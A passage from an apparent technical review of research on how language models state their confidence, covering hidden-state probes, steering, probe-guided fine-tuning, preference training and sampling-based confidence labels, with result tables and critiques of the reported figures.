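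The measurement does not fully support that explanation. The joint prompt tells the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and the hidden state comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has done any reasoning. The change must therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem. The two headline figures also come from different layers.

In Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA test, where Qwen3-14B reasoned, answered and rated its answer in one response, it still tended to state more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. A negative cosine therefore doesn't mean that models state more confidence when they are more likely to be wrong.

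The two accounts conflict most directly over what stated confidence contains. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as the result of evaluating the answer, while Miao and Ungar describe it as nearly independent of the model's chance of being right. Much of the conflict may come from the set-ups. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma to judge an answer it could see, whereas Miao and Ungar asked smaller models to predict whether they would solve a problem before attempting it. A model could be poor at that prediction and still evaluate a finished answer reasonably well. Settling the matter would require fitting both probes at the line break after the answer and measuring the correlation between their outputs.

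### Steering the stated number to the probe's estimate

If the model's stated confidence does not reflect a good internal estimate, steering might correct it without fine-tuning. Miao and Ungar first showed that steering changes the stated number. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Mistral's average stated confidence was 23% under strong negative steering, 65% in the middle of the steering range, and 99% under strong positive steering. A steering vector built only from MATH also worked on other datasets, though much less well for Qwen, whose average stated confidence on TriviaQA rose only from 53% to 64%.

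A single steering strength would raise or lower every answer's confidence together, so their pipeline chooses a strength for each question:

1. A probe reads the hidden state at the end of the problem and predicts the model's accuracy on it. Isotonic regression, fitted on validation questions, corrects the scale of this prediction, which becomes the target confidence.
2. On the validation questions, the researchers try strengths from −2.0 to +2.0 in steps of 0.1 and record the average confidence that the model states at each. This gives a curve from strength to stated confidence.
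3. For a new question, they read the curve backwards to find the strength that should produce the target.
4. The model states its confidence under that steering, in a separate pass from the one in which it solves the problem. The final figure is the average of 50 such statements.

The separate pass is necessary because steering during joint generation made the solutions less accurate. The results below are all on MATH, with ECE on a scale from 0 to 1. Despite its name, SteerConf is a prompting method that collects confidence scores under prompts ranging from cautious to confident and combines them.

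| ECE | Answer's token probability | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Stated confidence, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but the factors in the table are 4.0 for Llama, 10.6 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen. The average distance between a question's stated confidence and its measured accuracy also fell, from 0.202 to 0.105 for Llama, from 0.400 to 0.093 for Mistral and from 0.369 to 0.118 for Qwen.

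The comparison favours the steered model because the pipeline learned the right scale from MATH validation questions, while the unsteered score was not corrected. Rescaling the stated confidence as well would have made the comparison fairer. The table also contains no measure of discrimination.

The result shows that the output can express the probe's estimate, but not that the model uses that estimate. The researchers compute the target outside the model and choose the steering strength that produces it, so the steered number follows the probe by construction. Anyone able to run the pipeline also has access to the hidden states and could display the probe's score directly, so steering is more useful as an experiment than as a product.

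### Does the number depend on the answer?

Seo, Lim and Kim (2026) offer another explanation in *ADVICE* (answer-dependent verbalized confidence estimation). They argue that a model's stated confidence depends little on the answer it has just given. According to Miao and Ungar, Seo et al. used attention and gradients to examine which parts of the text influence the stated number, and identified this "answer-independence" as a driver of overconfidence. Seo et al. propose fine-tuning as the remedy.

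This fits fairly well with Xi and colleagues' finding that stated confidence was only a little better than chance at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. The model's score for York may depend mostly on the City of Culture question rather than on the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. When they stopped all later tokens from attending to the answer, 70% of Gemma's ratings changed, so the rating depends on the answer in some way. But this intervention, like the averaged answer in the patching experiment, leaves the model with no intelligible answer to judge. Gemma might need to see an answer to rate it highly, but still be unable to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. Replacing only "Glasgow" with "York" in the prompt would test that ability more directly.

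### Confidence as a decision to commit

Stated confidence may also express how willing the model is to stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tests this by having a model answer a question and rate its answer on a ten-class scale. The model later sees the question and its answer again, together with its chain of thought if it is a reasoning model, and chooses between committing to the answer and abstaining. The usual prompt for this choice urges caution, so the paper also uses a neutral version to check whether the caution affects the result. Xi and colleagues base their diagnosis on a finding of this kind, that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer far better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

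This pattern alone only weakly suggests that stated confidence does not depend on the evidence. The same model produces both the confidence rating and the choice from the same text, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. A model with a firm misconception would commit to a wrong answer even if its stated confidence perfectly matched its internal signal.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it compares stated confidence with another confidence signal. The researchers gave 1,000 factual questions with four options each to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. For each question they recorded the model's stated confidence and the probability it assigned to its chosen option, which they rescaled to match accuracy. They then repeated the questions with a fifth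 option, to abstain. Stated confidence was worse than option probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models it helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for option probability and question difficulty. Stated confidence is therefore related to what the model will do and is not just a noisier copy of the option probability.

Stated confidence and option probability correlated at only about 0.3–0.4. In Gemma, a probe at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in option probability. The two relied mostly on different information in the hidden state. Kumaran and colleagues see both signals as partial readouts of a richer internal representation.

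But that representation contained little information about correctness. The probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59, no better than the option probability's 0.62. The questions came from SimpleQA, the benchmark family on which Xi and colleagues' probe was also weakest. On questions this hard, much of the problem may be that the model has little signal to report. A probe that reads the hidden state after the answer might still find more.

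### Wording and the narrow range of scores

The same mismatch appears when models express uncertainty in words. Xi and colleagues report that Ji and colleagues (2025) found a single linear direction in the hidden states that governs how uncertain an answer sounds. This direction is only loosely related to semantic uncertainty, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. A model whose samples name five different cities has high semantic uncertainty, even if each answer sounds certain. Xi and colleagues conclude that the expression of uncertainty has its own cause, separate from the evidence for the answer. Ji and colleagues also steered the model to change how uncertain its answers sounded, but they did not use correctness as the target.

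In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks and found that the mismatch is general. They measured internal confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rather than a probe's score. Across individual answers, its correlation with stated confidence averaged only 0.135. Averages over whole tasks, models and prompts correlated at 0.483, so comparing averages greatly overstates the agreement on individual answers.

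Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weak correlation to the narrow range of the scores. A model that writes 9 out of 10 after every answer states the same confidence for all of them, even if it distinguishes them well internally. Instruction tuning seems to make calibration worse, since the average expected calibration error of stated confidence was 0.287 in instruction-tuned models and 0.191 in base models. The correlation was slightly higher in the instruction-tuned models (0.172 against 0.118), but this difference was not statistically significant. Adding criticism or praise to the prompt could raise the stated scores but did not improve the agreement.

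Qwen3-14B's stated confidence is crowded in the same way on multiple-choice questions. Xi and colleagues asked each question with the options in four different orders. Because the stated score was near 0.9 for almost every answer, its standard deviation across the orders was only 0.018, compared with 0.051 for the probe's score. The order of the options affected the hidden states more than the stated score.

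Crowding can't fully explain the mismatch, because squeezing a good internal estimate into a narrow range would keep the answers in the same order, apart from ties. But Qwen's stated confidence ranks answers less well than the probe does, either because the model rounds different estimates to the same score or because other factors affect the score.

### A signal the output ignores, or one the model never forms?

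Miao and Ungar call overconfidence "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The best support for this view is that hidden states predict accuracy much better than the stated number does, on the same questions and often before the model has answered. The steering experiments also show that a model can be steered to state almost any confidence level, so the output itself doesn't prevent it from stating low confidence. This remains true after instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B states 88% confidence on average, and steering it with a vector taken from the base model can lower this to 11% or raise it to 96%.

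A probe can predict correctness even if the model never forms its own estimate of it. The probe's weights are fitted using an answer key, so the probe may combine information in the model in a way the model itself never does. In experiments by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, probes could also read both correctness and stated confidence at tokens where steering had no effect, so information can be easy to read at a token without influencing the rating there.

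Fine-tuning could help whether or not the model already forms a good internal estimate of its correctness. It has to connect that estimate to the stated number if one exists, and otherwise teach the model to combine its internal signals into one. Either change could lower expected calibration error (ECE), so telling them apart would take interventions on the fine-tuned model, such as activation patching.

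## How is a model trained to state its probe's score?

The most direct method is to write the probe's score into the model's own answers and fine-tune the model on them. Xi and colleagues call their version probe-guided self-distillation, or Probe-SD. Distillation trains one model, the student, on labels from another source, the teacher. In Probe-SD, the probe is the teacher, and the reasoning model generates the example texts. After training, the researchers discard the probe, and the student states its confidence in ordinary text.

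### Sampling and scoring

Xi and colleagues took 15,000 training questions from TriviaQA and sampled 20 traces for each, 300,000 in total. A trace is a complete response: the chain of thought, the answer and the stated confidence. They sampled at a temperature of 1.5, although they tested the finished models at 0.6. Sampling at temperature $T$ makes each candidate token's probability proportional to $P(k)^{1/T}$, where $P(k)$ is its probability at temperature 1. If one token is nine times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is about 39 times as likely at 0.6 but only about 4 times at 1.5, so a higher temperature gives more varied traces. But students trained on traces sampled at 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 had accuracies within 0.6 percentage points of each other on every test set.

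The probe reads the hidden state $h_i$ just before the answer in trace $i$. Its score then becomes a whole number from 1 to 100, which is the new label $s'_i$:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad s'_i = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(\mathrm{round}(100\,p_i),\,1,\,100\bigr)$$

The clip only turns a 0 into a 1, because the prompt's scale starts at 1.

A higher temperature also shifts the hidden states, so the researchers chose the probe again using validation traces sampled at a temperature of 1.5. The layer stayed the same for Qwen but moved from 20 to 24 for Ministral. In an earlier version of the experiment, using the low-temperature probe on high-temperature traces nearly doubled Ministral's average ECE, from 0.054 to 0.100, but did not increase Qwen's.

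### Replacing the number

In the City of Culture trace, Qwen chooses York in its chain of thought, adds that it is "not 100% sure", and then writes "My confidence is around 85% because I've heard this before". The response ends with "York, 85". The probe's weighted sum is about 0.69, which corresponds to a score of 0.665 and a label of 66. (The published score is rounded, so it doesn't show whether the label should be 66 or 67.) A script then changes 85 to 66 in both places and leaves everything else unchanged, including the wrong answer.

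The script finds the confidence numbers in the chain of thought by looking for values from 1 to 100 next to words such as "confident", "sure" or "likely", and it skips dates and counts. It leaves the reasons unchanged. For example, "Because I've heard this before" was the reason given for 85 in the original and is the reason given for 66 in the training text. The student therefore learns from explanations that played no part in producing its labels.

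The new label reduces the squared error on York from 0.72 to 0.44. But the probe also lowers the confidence of some right answers. When asked which New York landmark is known as "The Crossroads of the World", Qwen correctly answered Times Square with a confidence of 95. The probe's label is 73, which raises the squared error from 0.003 to 0.073. The method relies on the probe being better on average, and individual labels can be worse than the numbers they replace.

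### Keeping traces whose wording fits

Changing only the numbers can produce contradictions, such as a chain of thought that calls an answer "definitely true" and then gives it a confidence of 35. Xi and colleagues therefore filter the traces with a second language model, Gemma-4-31B-it, and keep at most one trace per question:

1. They sort the question's 20 traces by how close each probe score is to the question's average, and start with the closest.
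2. The judge model lists every confidence number in the chain of thought. If there are several, or if one contradicts the final score, they reject the trace.
3. The script replaces the numbers.
4. The judge rates how well the reasoning, the confidence wording and the new score fit together, from 1 to 5. The first trace to get a 5 goes into the training set, and the search for that question stops.

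The judge's instructions allow at most a 2 when confident wording comes with a score below 40 or uncertain wording comes with a score above 80. York's original 85 would probably have failed this test because the chain of thought is so hesitant, whereas 66 falls in the range where the instructions call for moderate confidence with some hedging. The judge doesn't see the correct answer, so the filter can't favour right answers directly.

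It can still change the mix of training examples. The effect was negligible for Qwen, where the search stopped after 1.43 traces on average and found a suitable trace for 14,951 of the 15,000 questions. For Ministral, the search took 3.11 traces on average and succeeded for 13,840 questions. Ministral's uncertain traces tend to be long, with several changes in confidence, so only about 19% of its traces with a probe score below 0.2 passed. This is a weakness because those are the traces from which a student could learn to express low confidence. When the researchers cut the set to 10,000 traces, they partly corrected for this by matching the original difficulty mix and accuracy. Compared with a random cut, this lowered average ECE from 0.123 to 0.105 for Ministral, but only from 0.094 to 0.091 for Qwen.

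### Fine-tuning with extra weight on the score

The ordinary fine-tuning loss counts every token equally, so a long chain of thought swamps the one or two tokens that contain the score. For Qwen, Xi and colleagues multiply the loss on the final score tokens by a weight $\omega = 3$. If $\ell_t = -\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$ is the ordinary loss on token $t$, and $S$ is the set of positions that hold the final score, the weighted loss is

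$$L = \sum_{t \notin S} \ell_t + \omega \sum_{t \in S} \ell_t$$

If a response has 400 tokens and two of them state the score, the weight raises the score's share of the total from 0.5% to about 1.5%. Ministral needs no extra weight because it usually writes its answer and score twice, once while thinking and once at the end.

The researchers update all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, and they make two passes over the 10,000 traces. The traces come from the finished reasoning model, but the student starts as the base model of the same family, before instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. It therefore has to learn the response format, the style of reasoning and the confidence from the same traces.

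Starting from the base model made the students slightly more accurate. Qwen's out-of-domain accuracy (the average over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified) was 0.279, against 0.258 for a student that started from the finished model. Its out-of-domain ECE was also lower, at 0.113 against 0.135. On TriviaQA, nearly all of the student's gain over the original model came from recalling the right answer more often somewhere in the chain of thought, in 78.9% of traces, up from 76.4%. This is self-distillation only in a loose sense, because the student's starting weights are not the ones whose hidden states the probe read.

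### Which parts of the recipe matter?

Xi and colleagues removed the weighting and then the relabelling from the Qwen recipe.

| Qwen3-14B | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, out-of-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain | Accuracy, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.258 |
| Fine-tuned, original scores, no weighting | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 | 0.281 |
| Fine-tuned, probe scores, no weighting | 0.033 | 0.129 | 0.768 | 0.280 |
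| Fine-tuned, probe scores, weighting | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.279 |

Almost all of the improvement in calibration comes from the relabelling. A student trained on the same kind of traces with their original scores was nearly as overconfident as the original model, so neither the base checkpoint nor the filtered examples fix the problem. Replacing the scores lowered the out-of-domain ECE by 0.393, and the weighting lowered it by another 0.016. Accuracy was the same in all three fine-tuned versions, so better answers can't explain the better calibration. The comparison doesn't include a version without the coherence filter, but the filter probably makes responses more consistent. When a Probe-SD response gave a confidence in its chain of thought, the final score differed from it by more than 20 points in only 0.1% of cases.

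The student follows its teacher most visibly where the original model was overconfident. On the tenth of TriviaQA questions where the original model was least confident, it stated an average confidence of 0.675, while the student stated 0.295. The student's average was much closer to the probe's 0.191, but still too high for an accuracy of 14%. On the tenth where the original model was most confident, the student stayed at about 0.99, so it had not simply learned to state lower numbers everywhere.

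The student's stated confidence is less well calibrated than the probe's scores, though it ranks answers almost as well. The probe's out-of-domain ECE, measured on the original model's answers, was 0.062, compared with 0.113 for the student. The AUROCs were much closer, at 0.795 for the probe and 0.783 for the student.

### One label for each question

Because the probe ranks answers to the same question only weakly, a variant called Probe-SD-Q drops the differences between a question's traces and uses the average probe score of its $N = 20$ samples as the label:

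$$\bar p_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j, \qquad s'_q = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(\mathrm{round}(100\,\bar p_q),\,1,\,100\bigr)$$

If the 20 scores for the City of Culture question averaged 0.60, the York trace would get a label of 60. A Glasgow trace would get the same label if the filter had picked one instead. The chosen traces and the rest of the training stay the same.

Averaging changes Qwen's labels by a mean of only 2.5 points, because the filter already favors traces close to the average. Ministral's labels change by 7.7 points, because its filter often has to select traces further from the average. Ministral also benefits more. Its out-of-domain ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.089, while Qwen's fell from 0.113 to 0.099, and Xi and colleagues recommend this version. Averaging loses little information if the differences between a question's traces are mostly noise, but it prevents the student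 from learning to give York a lower number than Glasgow.

### LoRA and the probabilities of the confidence tokens

Cacioli (2026) developed a similar method in parallel, called probe-targeted confidence-calibrated supervised fine-tuning. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* tests it on eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their average stated confidence was about 95–99%, while linear probes on seven of the eight had AUROCs of 0.76–0.88. The student learns a continuous confidence score from the probe instead of a right-or-wrong label. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a related LoRA recipe on Gemma 3 4B, but takes its targets from the number of correct answers among ten samples.

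Cacioli adds LoRA matrices to the key and output matrices in each adapted attention layer, and to the three matrices of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. In attention, the query and key matrices determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The value matrix determines what information the earlier tokens supply, and the output matrix writes the collected information back into the hidden state. Cacioli leaves the query and value matrices unchanged, as well as the final matrix that turns hidden states into token probabilities.

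This choice fits Cacioli's diagnosis that the internal correctness signal exists but little of it reaches the position where the model writes its confidence. Adapting the keys can change which earlier tokens the model attends to at that position. Because the final matrix is fixed, the stated number can change only if the hidden state at that position changes.

On models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the stated confidence recovered 91–115% of the probe's discrimination. A figure above 100% means the fine-tuned model ranked its answers better than the probe did. Averaged over six random seeds per model, the AUROC was 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B.

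For models in the 70-billion-parameter range, Cacioli trained in two successive stages and read the confidence from token probabilities instead of the text. This keeps information that is lost in the written number. Suppose that, at the confidence position, the model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 on "95" and 0.1 on "90", and another 0.5 on "95", 0.3 on "90" and 0.2 on "60". A model that always writes its most likely token states 95 for both. The probability-weighted averages are 94.5 and 86.5, so the second answer ranks lower. With this method, the two-stage training closed 66% of the gap to the probe, with an AUROC of 0.797. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reading the token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.862, higher than the probe's.

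These results show good discrimination, but they address a slightly different question from Xi and colleagues'. Cacioli's ECE of 0.042 was measured after Platt scaling, so it doesn't show that the model's unadjusted numbers are calibrated. Users who see only the text also can't read token probabilities. The result for the largest models is evidence that the signal has reached the output layer, but it doesn't yet give those users a stated confidence they can use.

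### Token probability as the internal reference

Training a probe requires an answer key. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by using the probability that the model assigns to its chosen option (A, B, C or D) as the internal reference. It aims to make the model's stated confidence match that probability whether or not the answer is right, so in the terms used here it trains for faithfulness rather than calibration.

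They also train differently, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses. The preferred response $y^+$ is a copy of the model's own response in which the option's probability has replaced the stated confidence. The rejected response $y^-$ is the original. DPO compares the model in training, $P_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before the training, $P_0$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid q)}{P_0(y^+\mid q)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid q)}{P_0(y^-\mid q)}\right]\right)$$

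The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Everything before the confidence number is identical in the two responses and cancels out, so the training signal begins at the number. Because the loss depends only on the difference, training can lower the loss by making the old number very unlikely, without making the new number likely. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because its loss falls only when the target becomes more probable.

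The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions from CosmosQA (reading comprehension) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). They tested the models on both datasets and on two out-of-domain sets, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. The figures below are averages over the four test sets. The distance is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and option probability. The correlation is Spearman's, which compares rankings.

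| Before → after training | Correlation | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34 → 0.42 | 9.9 → 5.0 | 74.4% → 74.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 → 0.13 | 22.5 → 48.9 | 52.1% → 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 → 0.23 | 38.7 → 44.5 | 45.8% → 56.3% |

The method worked only for Gemma, and even that result is doubtful. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues point out that most of Gemma's confidence values of both kinds were between 90% and 100% before training, so the distance may have shrunk partly because the model learned to state high numbers even more often. The higher correlation suggests that some of the improvement is real.

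Mistral got much worse. On CosmosQA, the average distance between its stated confidence and the option probabilities rose from 19.5 to 52.5 points, while the differences between the two had a standard deviation of only 23. These figures imply that the stated numbers were shifted in one direction by at least 47 points on average. This is consistent with the loophole in the loss, which lets a model move away from its old numbers without moving to the right ones, but the published results don't test this explanation. Accuracy also changed, which is another warning sign because the pairs differ only in the confidence number. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 33% to 21%, and Llama's on OpenBookQA rose from 47% to 64%.

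The researchers acknowledge that even perfect alignment would help a user only if the option probability were a better guide to correctness than the stated confidence. For reasoning models, it may not be. In Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA test, the average probability of Qwen's answer tokens had an ECE of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.636, both worse than the stated confidence (0.178 and 0.825). A student trained on those probabilities would have learned a worse confidence score than the one it started with. A reasoning model has usually settled on its answer in the chain of thought before writing it, so a high token probability may mean little more than that the model is repeating itself.

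### Predicting the probe's score before the model answers

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) also uses a probe as the teacher, but the student is a second small predictor, and the language model stays unchanged. The predictor is trained to estimate, before the model answers, how confident a probe would be afterwards. A system could then decide to look something up or call a stronger model without first generating a full answer. Estimating confidence after a full answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute.

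Confidence predicts correctness better when it is measured after the model answers. On mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 when the model gave it before answering and 0.79 when it gave it afterwards. The difference was smaller for probes on open models, but it appeared in factual recall, logic and mathematics.

The method has two stages. Kale first fits an ordinary correctness probe to the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asks for confidence after the answer. This teacher gives each example a score $t_i$. A ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, then learns to predict that score from the hidden state $h_i^{\text{pre}}$ at the end of a similar prompt before the answer. Apart from the penalty, it minimises

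$$\sum_i \bigl(D(h_i^{\text{pre}}) - t_i\bigr)^2$$

where $D$ is the new predictor. Kale compared it with a probe fitted directly to right and wrong answers from the same early hidden state, on five open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

| AUROC | Direct probe before the answer | Distilled predictor before the answer | Teacher probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
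| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, distillation closes 58%, 72% and 53% of the gap between the direct probe and the teacher. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, which don't follow from the averages and may come from calculating a percentage for each model and then averaging them. On factual recall, the ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 for the teacher.

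The teacher probably helps because its labels are less noisy, as the student gets no more information from the model than the direct probe does. If the model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, a single answer gives the direct probe a label of 1 or 0, while a good teacher gives a label close to 0.7. Both kinds of label have the same average, but the teacher's labels vary less, so the student needs fewer examples to learn that average. The benefit also depends on the type of regression. In a smaller comparison on factual questions, ridge regression had an ECE of 0.121 with the teacher's scores and 0.220 with right-and-wrong labels, but logistic regression did better with the right-and-wrong labels (0.156) than with the teacher's scores (0.183).

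Kale also describes the method as very data-efficient, because the distilled predictor beat the direct probe with only 25 training examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the distilled predictor's ECE was 0.276, compared with 0.337 for the direct probe. But the teacher had been trained on the full training set, which contains many more right-and-wrong labels, and its scores carried some of that information. The result shows that 25 scores from a good teacher are more useful for training than 25 raw outcomes, but a user would still have to collect the outcomes to train the teacher.

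The predictor transferred to new datasets of the same kind. With 500 training examples, it had a lower ECE than the direct probe on all five models. When transferred across domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics, it did better than the direct probe at some training sizes and worse at others, and both had ECEs of about 0.55 or higher.

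## How is a model trained on its measured accuracy or on the agreement of its samples?

A researcher can create confidence labels without a probe by asking the model the same question many times and calculating the share of answers that are correct. The researcher then writes that share into the training text as the stated confidence and fine-tunes the model on it. This method requires no access to hidden states, but it needs an answer key unless the label is based on how often the sampled answers agree.

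Lin and colleagues introduced this kind of label in 2022, but they measured accuracy per type of arithmetic question rather than per question. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a label, and kept the answers fixed so that only the confidence changed. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for the constant confidence that fit the training set best. On multiplication and division, the fine-tuned model scored 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153.

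When the labels were words, five first names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 was apparently learning a code for levels of accuracy, and the ordinary meaning of the words didn't help.

### How precise is the count?

If $c$ of $K$ samples are right, the label is $\hat p = c/K$. When the samples are independent and the model's true chance of being right is $p$, the typical error of the label is

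$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

| Standard error of the label | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| True accuracy 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Halving a label's sampling error takes four times as many samples. With ten samples, a question that the model gets right half the time has an 11% chance of a label of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. A question with a true accuracy of 0.9 has a 35% chance of ten correct answers, so a label of 1.0 is weak evidence that the model always gets the question right.

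These errors partly cancel out during training, because a label is as likely to be too high as too low. If a model can't tell 1,000 questions apart and each has a true accuracy of 0.5, the average of their labels will be very close to 0.5.

The usual fine-tuning loss gives no credit for near misses, so the model learns how often each confidence label occurs rather than the average label. If it always writes its most likely token, it will state the most common label. Suppose 60% of a group of similar questions have the label 95 and 40% have the label 5. The average is 59, but the model will write 95 every time.

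### Training only the confidence tokens

In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained two small models that reason step by step to state their measured accuracy as their confidence. They sampled ten solutions to each of about 750 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and labelled each problem with the share of right answers. They then trained LoRA matrices with the usual fine-tuning loss, restricted to the confidence tokens so that it doesn't train the model to copy any particular solution, right or wrong. The model states its confidence after its answer, in reply to a separate prompt.

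| GSM8K test set, before → after | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.506 → 0.813 | 68.7% → 71.3% | 227 → 289 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.496 → 0.677 | 67.9% → 69.6% | 250 → 292 |

Llama also began to check its own work. GPT-4.1 judged that 20% of its responses contained a check such as a recalculation, up from under 1.5%. Responses with the lowest stated confidence were nearly five times as long as the original model's average. This is surprising because the loss ignores the reasoning, but the LoRA matrices act on every token, so a change that helps the model state its confidence can also alter how it reasons.

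An ablation with random confidence labels helps to show what the real labels contribute. Llama's ECE was only 0.05 higher with random labels than with real ones, or about 0.11. The original model's ECE was 0.207, so training on random labels produced about two-thirds of the improvement, probably because it also taught the model to stop stating near-certainty every time. The AUROC with random labels would be more informative, but Jang and colleagues don't report it.

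Random labels removed most of the gain in length (49 of 62 tokens) and in accuracy (2.1 of 2.7 points), so the longer responses seem to depend on informative labels. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because 2.7 points is only about 35 of the 1,320 test questions.

When the model had to state its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy fell below the original model's. The drop was steep unless the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model's text.

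Jang and colleagues also used this confidence-first prompt to decide when the model should try again. On the 143 problems with a stated confidence of 10, a second attempt raised accuracy by 55 percentage points. But if the model had a one-in-ten chance on these problems, most second attempts should have failed too. Part of the gain may come from undoing harm that the confidence-first prompt caused.

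### A separate label for each answer

Jang and colleagues give every answer to a question the same label. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, label each answer separately:

1. They sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and merge the answers that have the same meaning. Their main experiments use multiple-choice questions, so this mostly amounts to reading off the chosen option.
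2. They compute each answer's share of the samples. Isotonic regression, fitted to right and wrong answers, turns this share into a probability of being right.
3. They sort the probabilities into five equal bins, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and append the phrase to the answer.
4. They fine-tune the model on these texts, with at most one wrong answer per question.

In the earlier City of Culture question, York appears in eight of ten samples and Glasgow in two, so York's share is 0.8. If answers with that share are right 70% of the time, York gets "high confidence" even though it is wrong, while Glasgow, the right answer, gets a low label. The answer key helps match the labels to how often answers with a given share are right, but it doesn't correct individual answers.

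Hager and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with two alternatives. One asks the original model for its confidence. The other, semantic clustering, draws 20 samples at test time and measures how much their meanings differ.

| | AUROC, original model asked | AUROC, semantic clustering | AUROC, fine-tuned | Accuracy, original model asked → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 | 61.3% → 53.2% |
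| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 | 68.5% → 65.3% |
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 63.7% → 60.1% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 | 72.1% → 71.2% |

The fine-tuned model ranked its answers best in all four cases, with a single response per question. Hager and colleagues see no notable loss of accuracy, but Llama's 8-point drop on MMLU is hard to dismiss, although the other baselines' accuracy on that test also varied, from 51% to 56%. There is no ECE to compare, because the five phrases have no obvious numerical values.

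Recalibrating the shares raised Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA from 0.680 to 0.784. Since isotonic regression can't improve a ranking, recalibration probably helped by spreading the labels over more bins. If a model picks the same option in nearly every sample even when it is wrong, most raw shares fall into the top bin, and the student is trained on "very high confidence" after almost every answer. Recalibration made almost no difference for two smaller models whose shares were already well calibrated.

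Adding wrong answers to the training text improved discrimination but lowered accuracy. In tests on Instruct-T5, a smaller model the researchers had trained themselves, including three wrong answers per question instead of none raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 and cut accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. The AUROC was fairly good even without wrong answers, perhaps because a right answer that the model rarely gives still gets a low label.

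The precise labels take a lot of compute to produce. Sampling for SocialIQA took 350 hours on A100 GPUs, whereas fine-tuning a model took three hours on two A100s.

### Why training needs low-confidence examples

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026), Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B on confidence labels that hardly varied. Cacioli pre-registered the study, filing the plan and the criteria for success before collecting the data. Gemma answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the label: 5% for none, 15% for one, and so on up to 95% for ten. The training text was Gemma's most frequent answer followed by this label.

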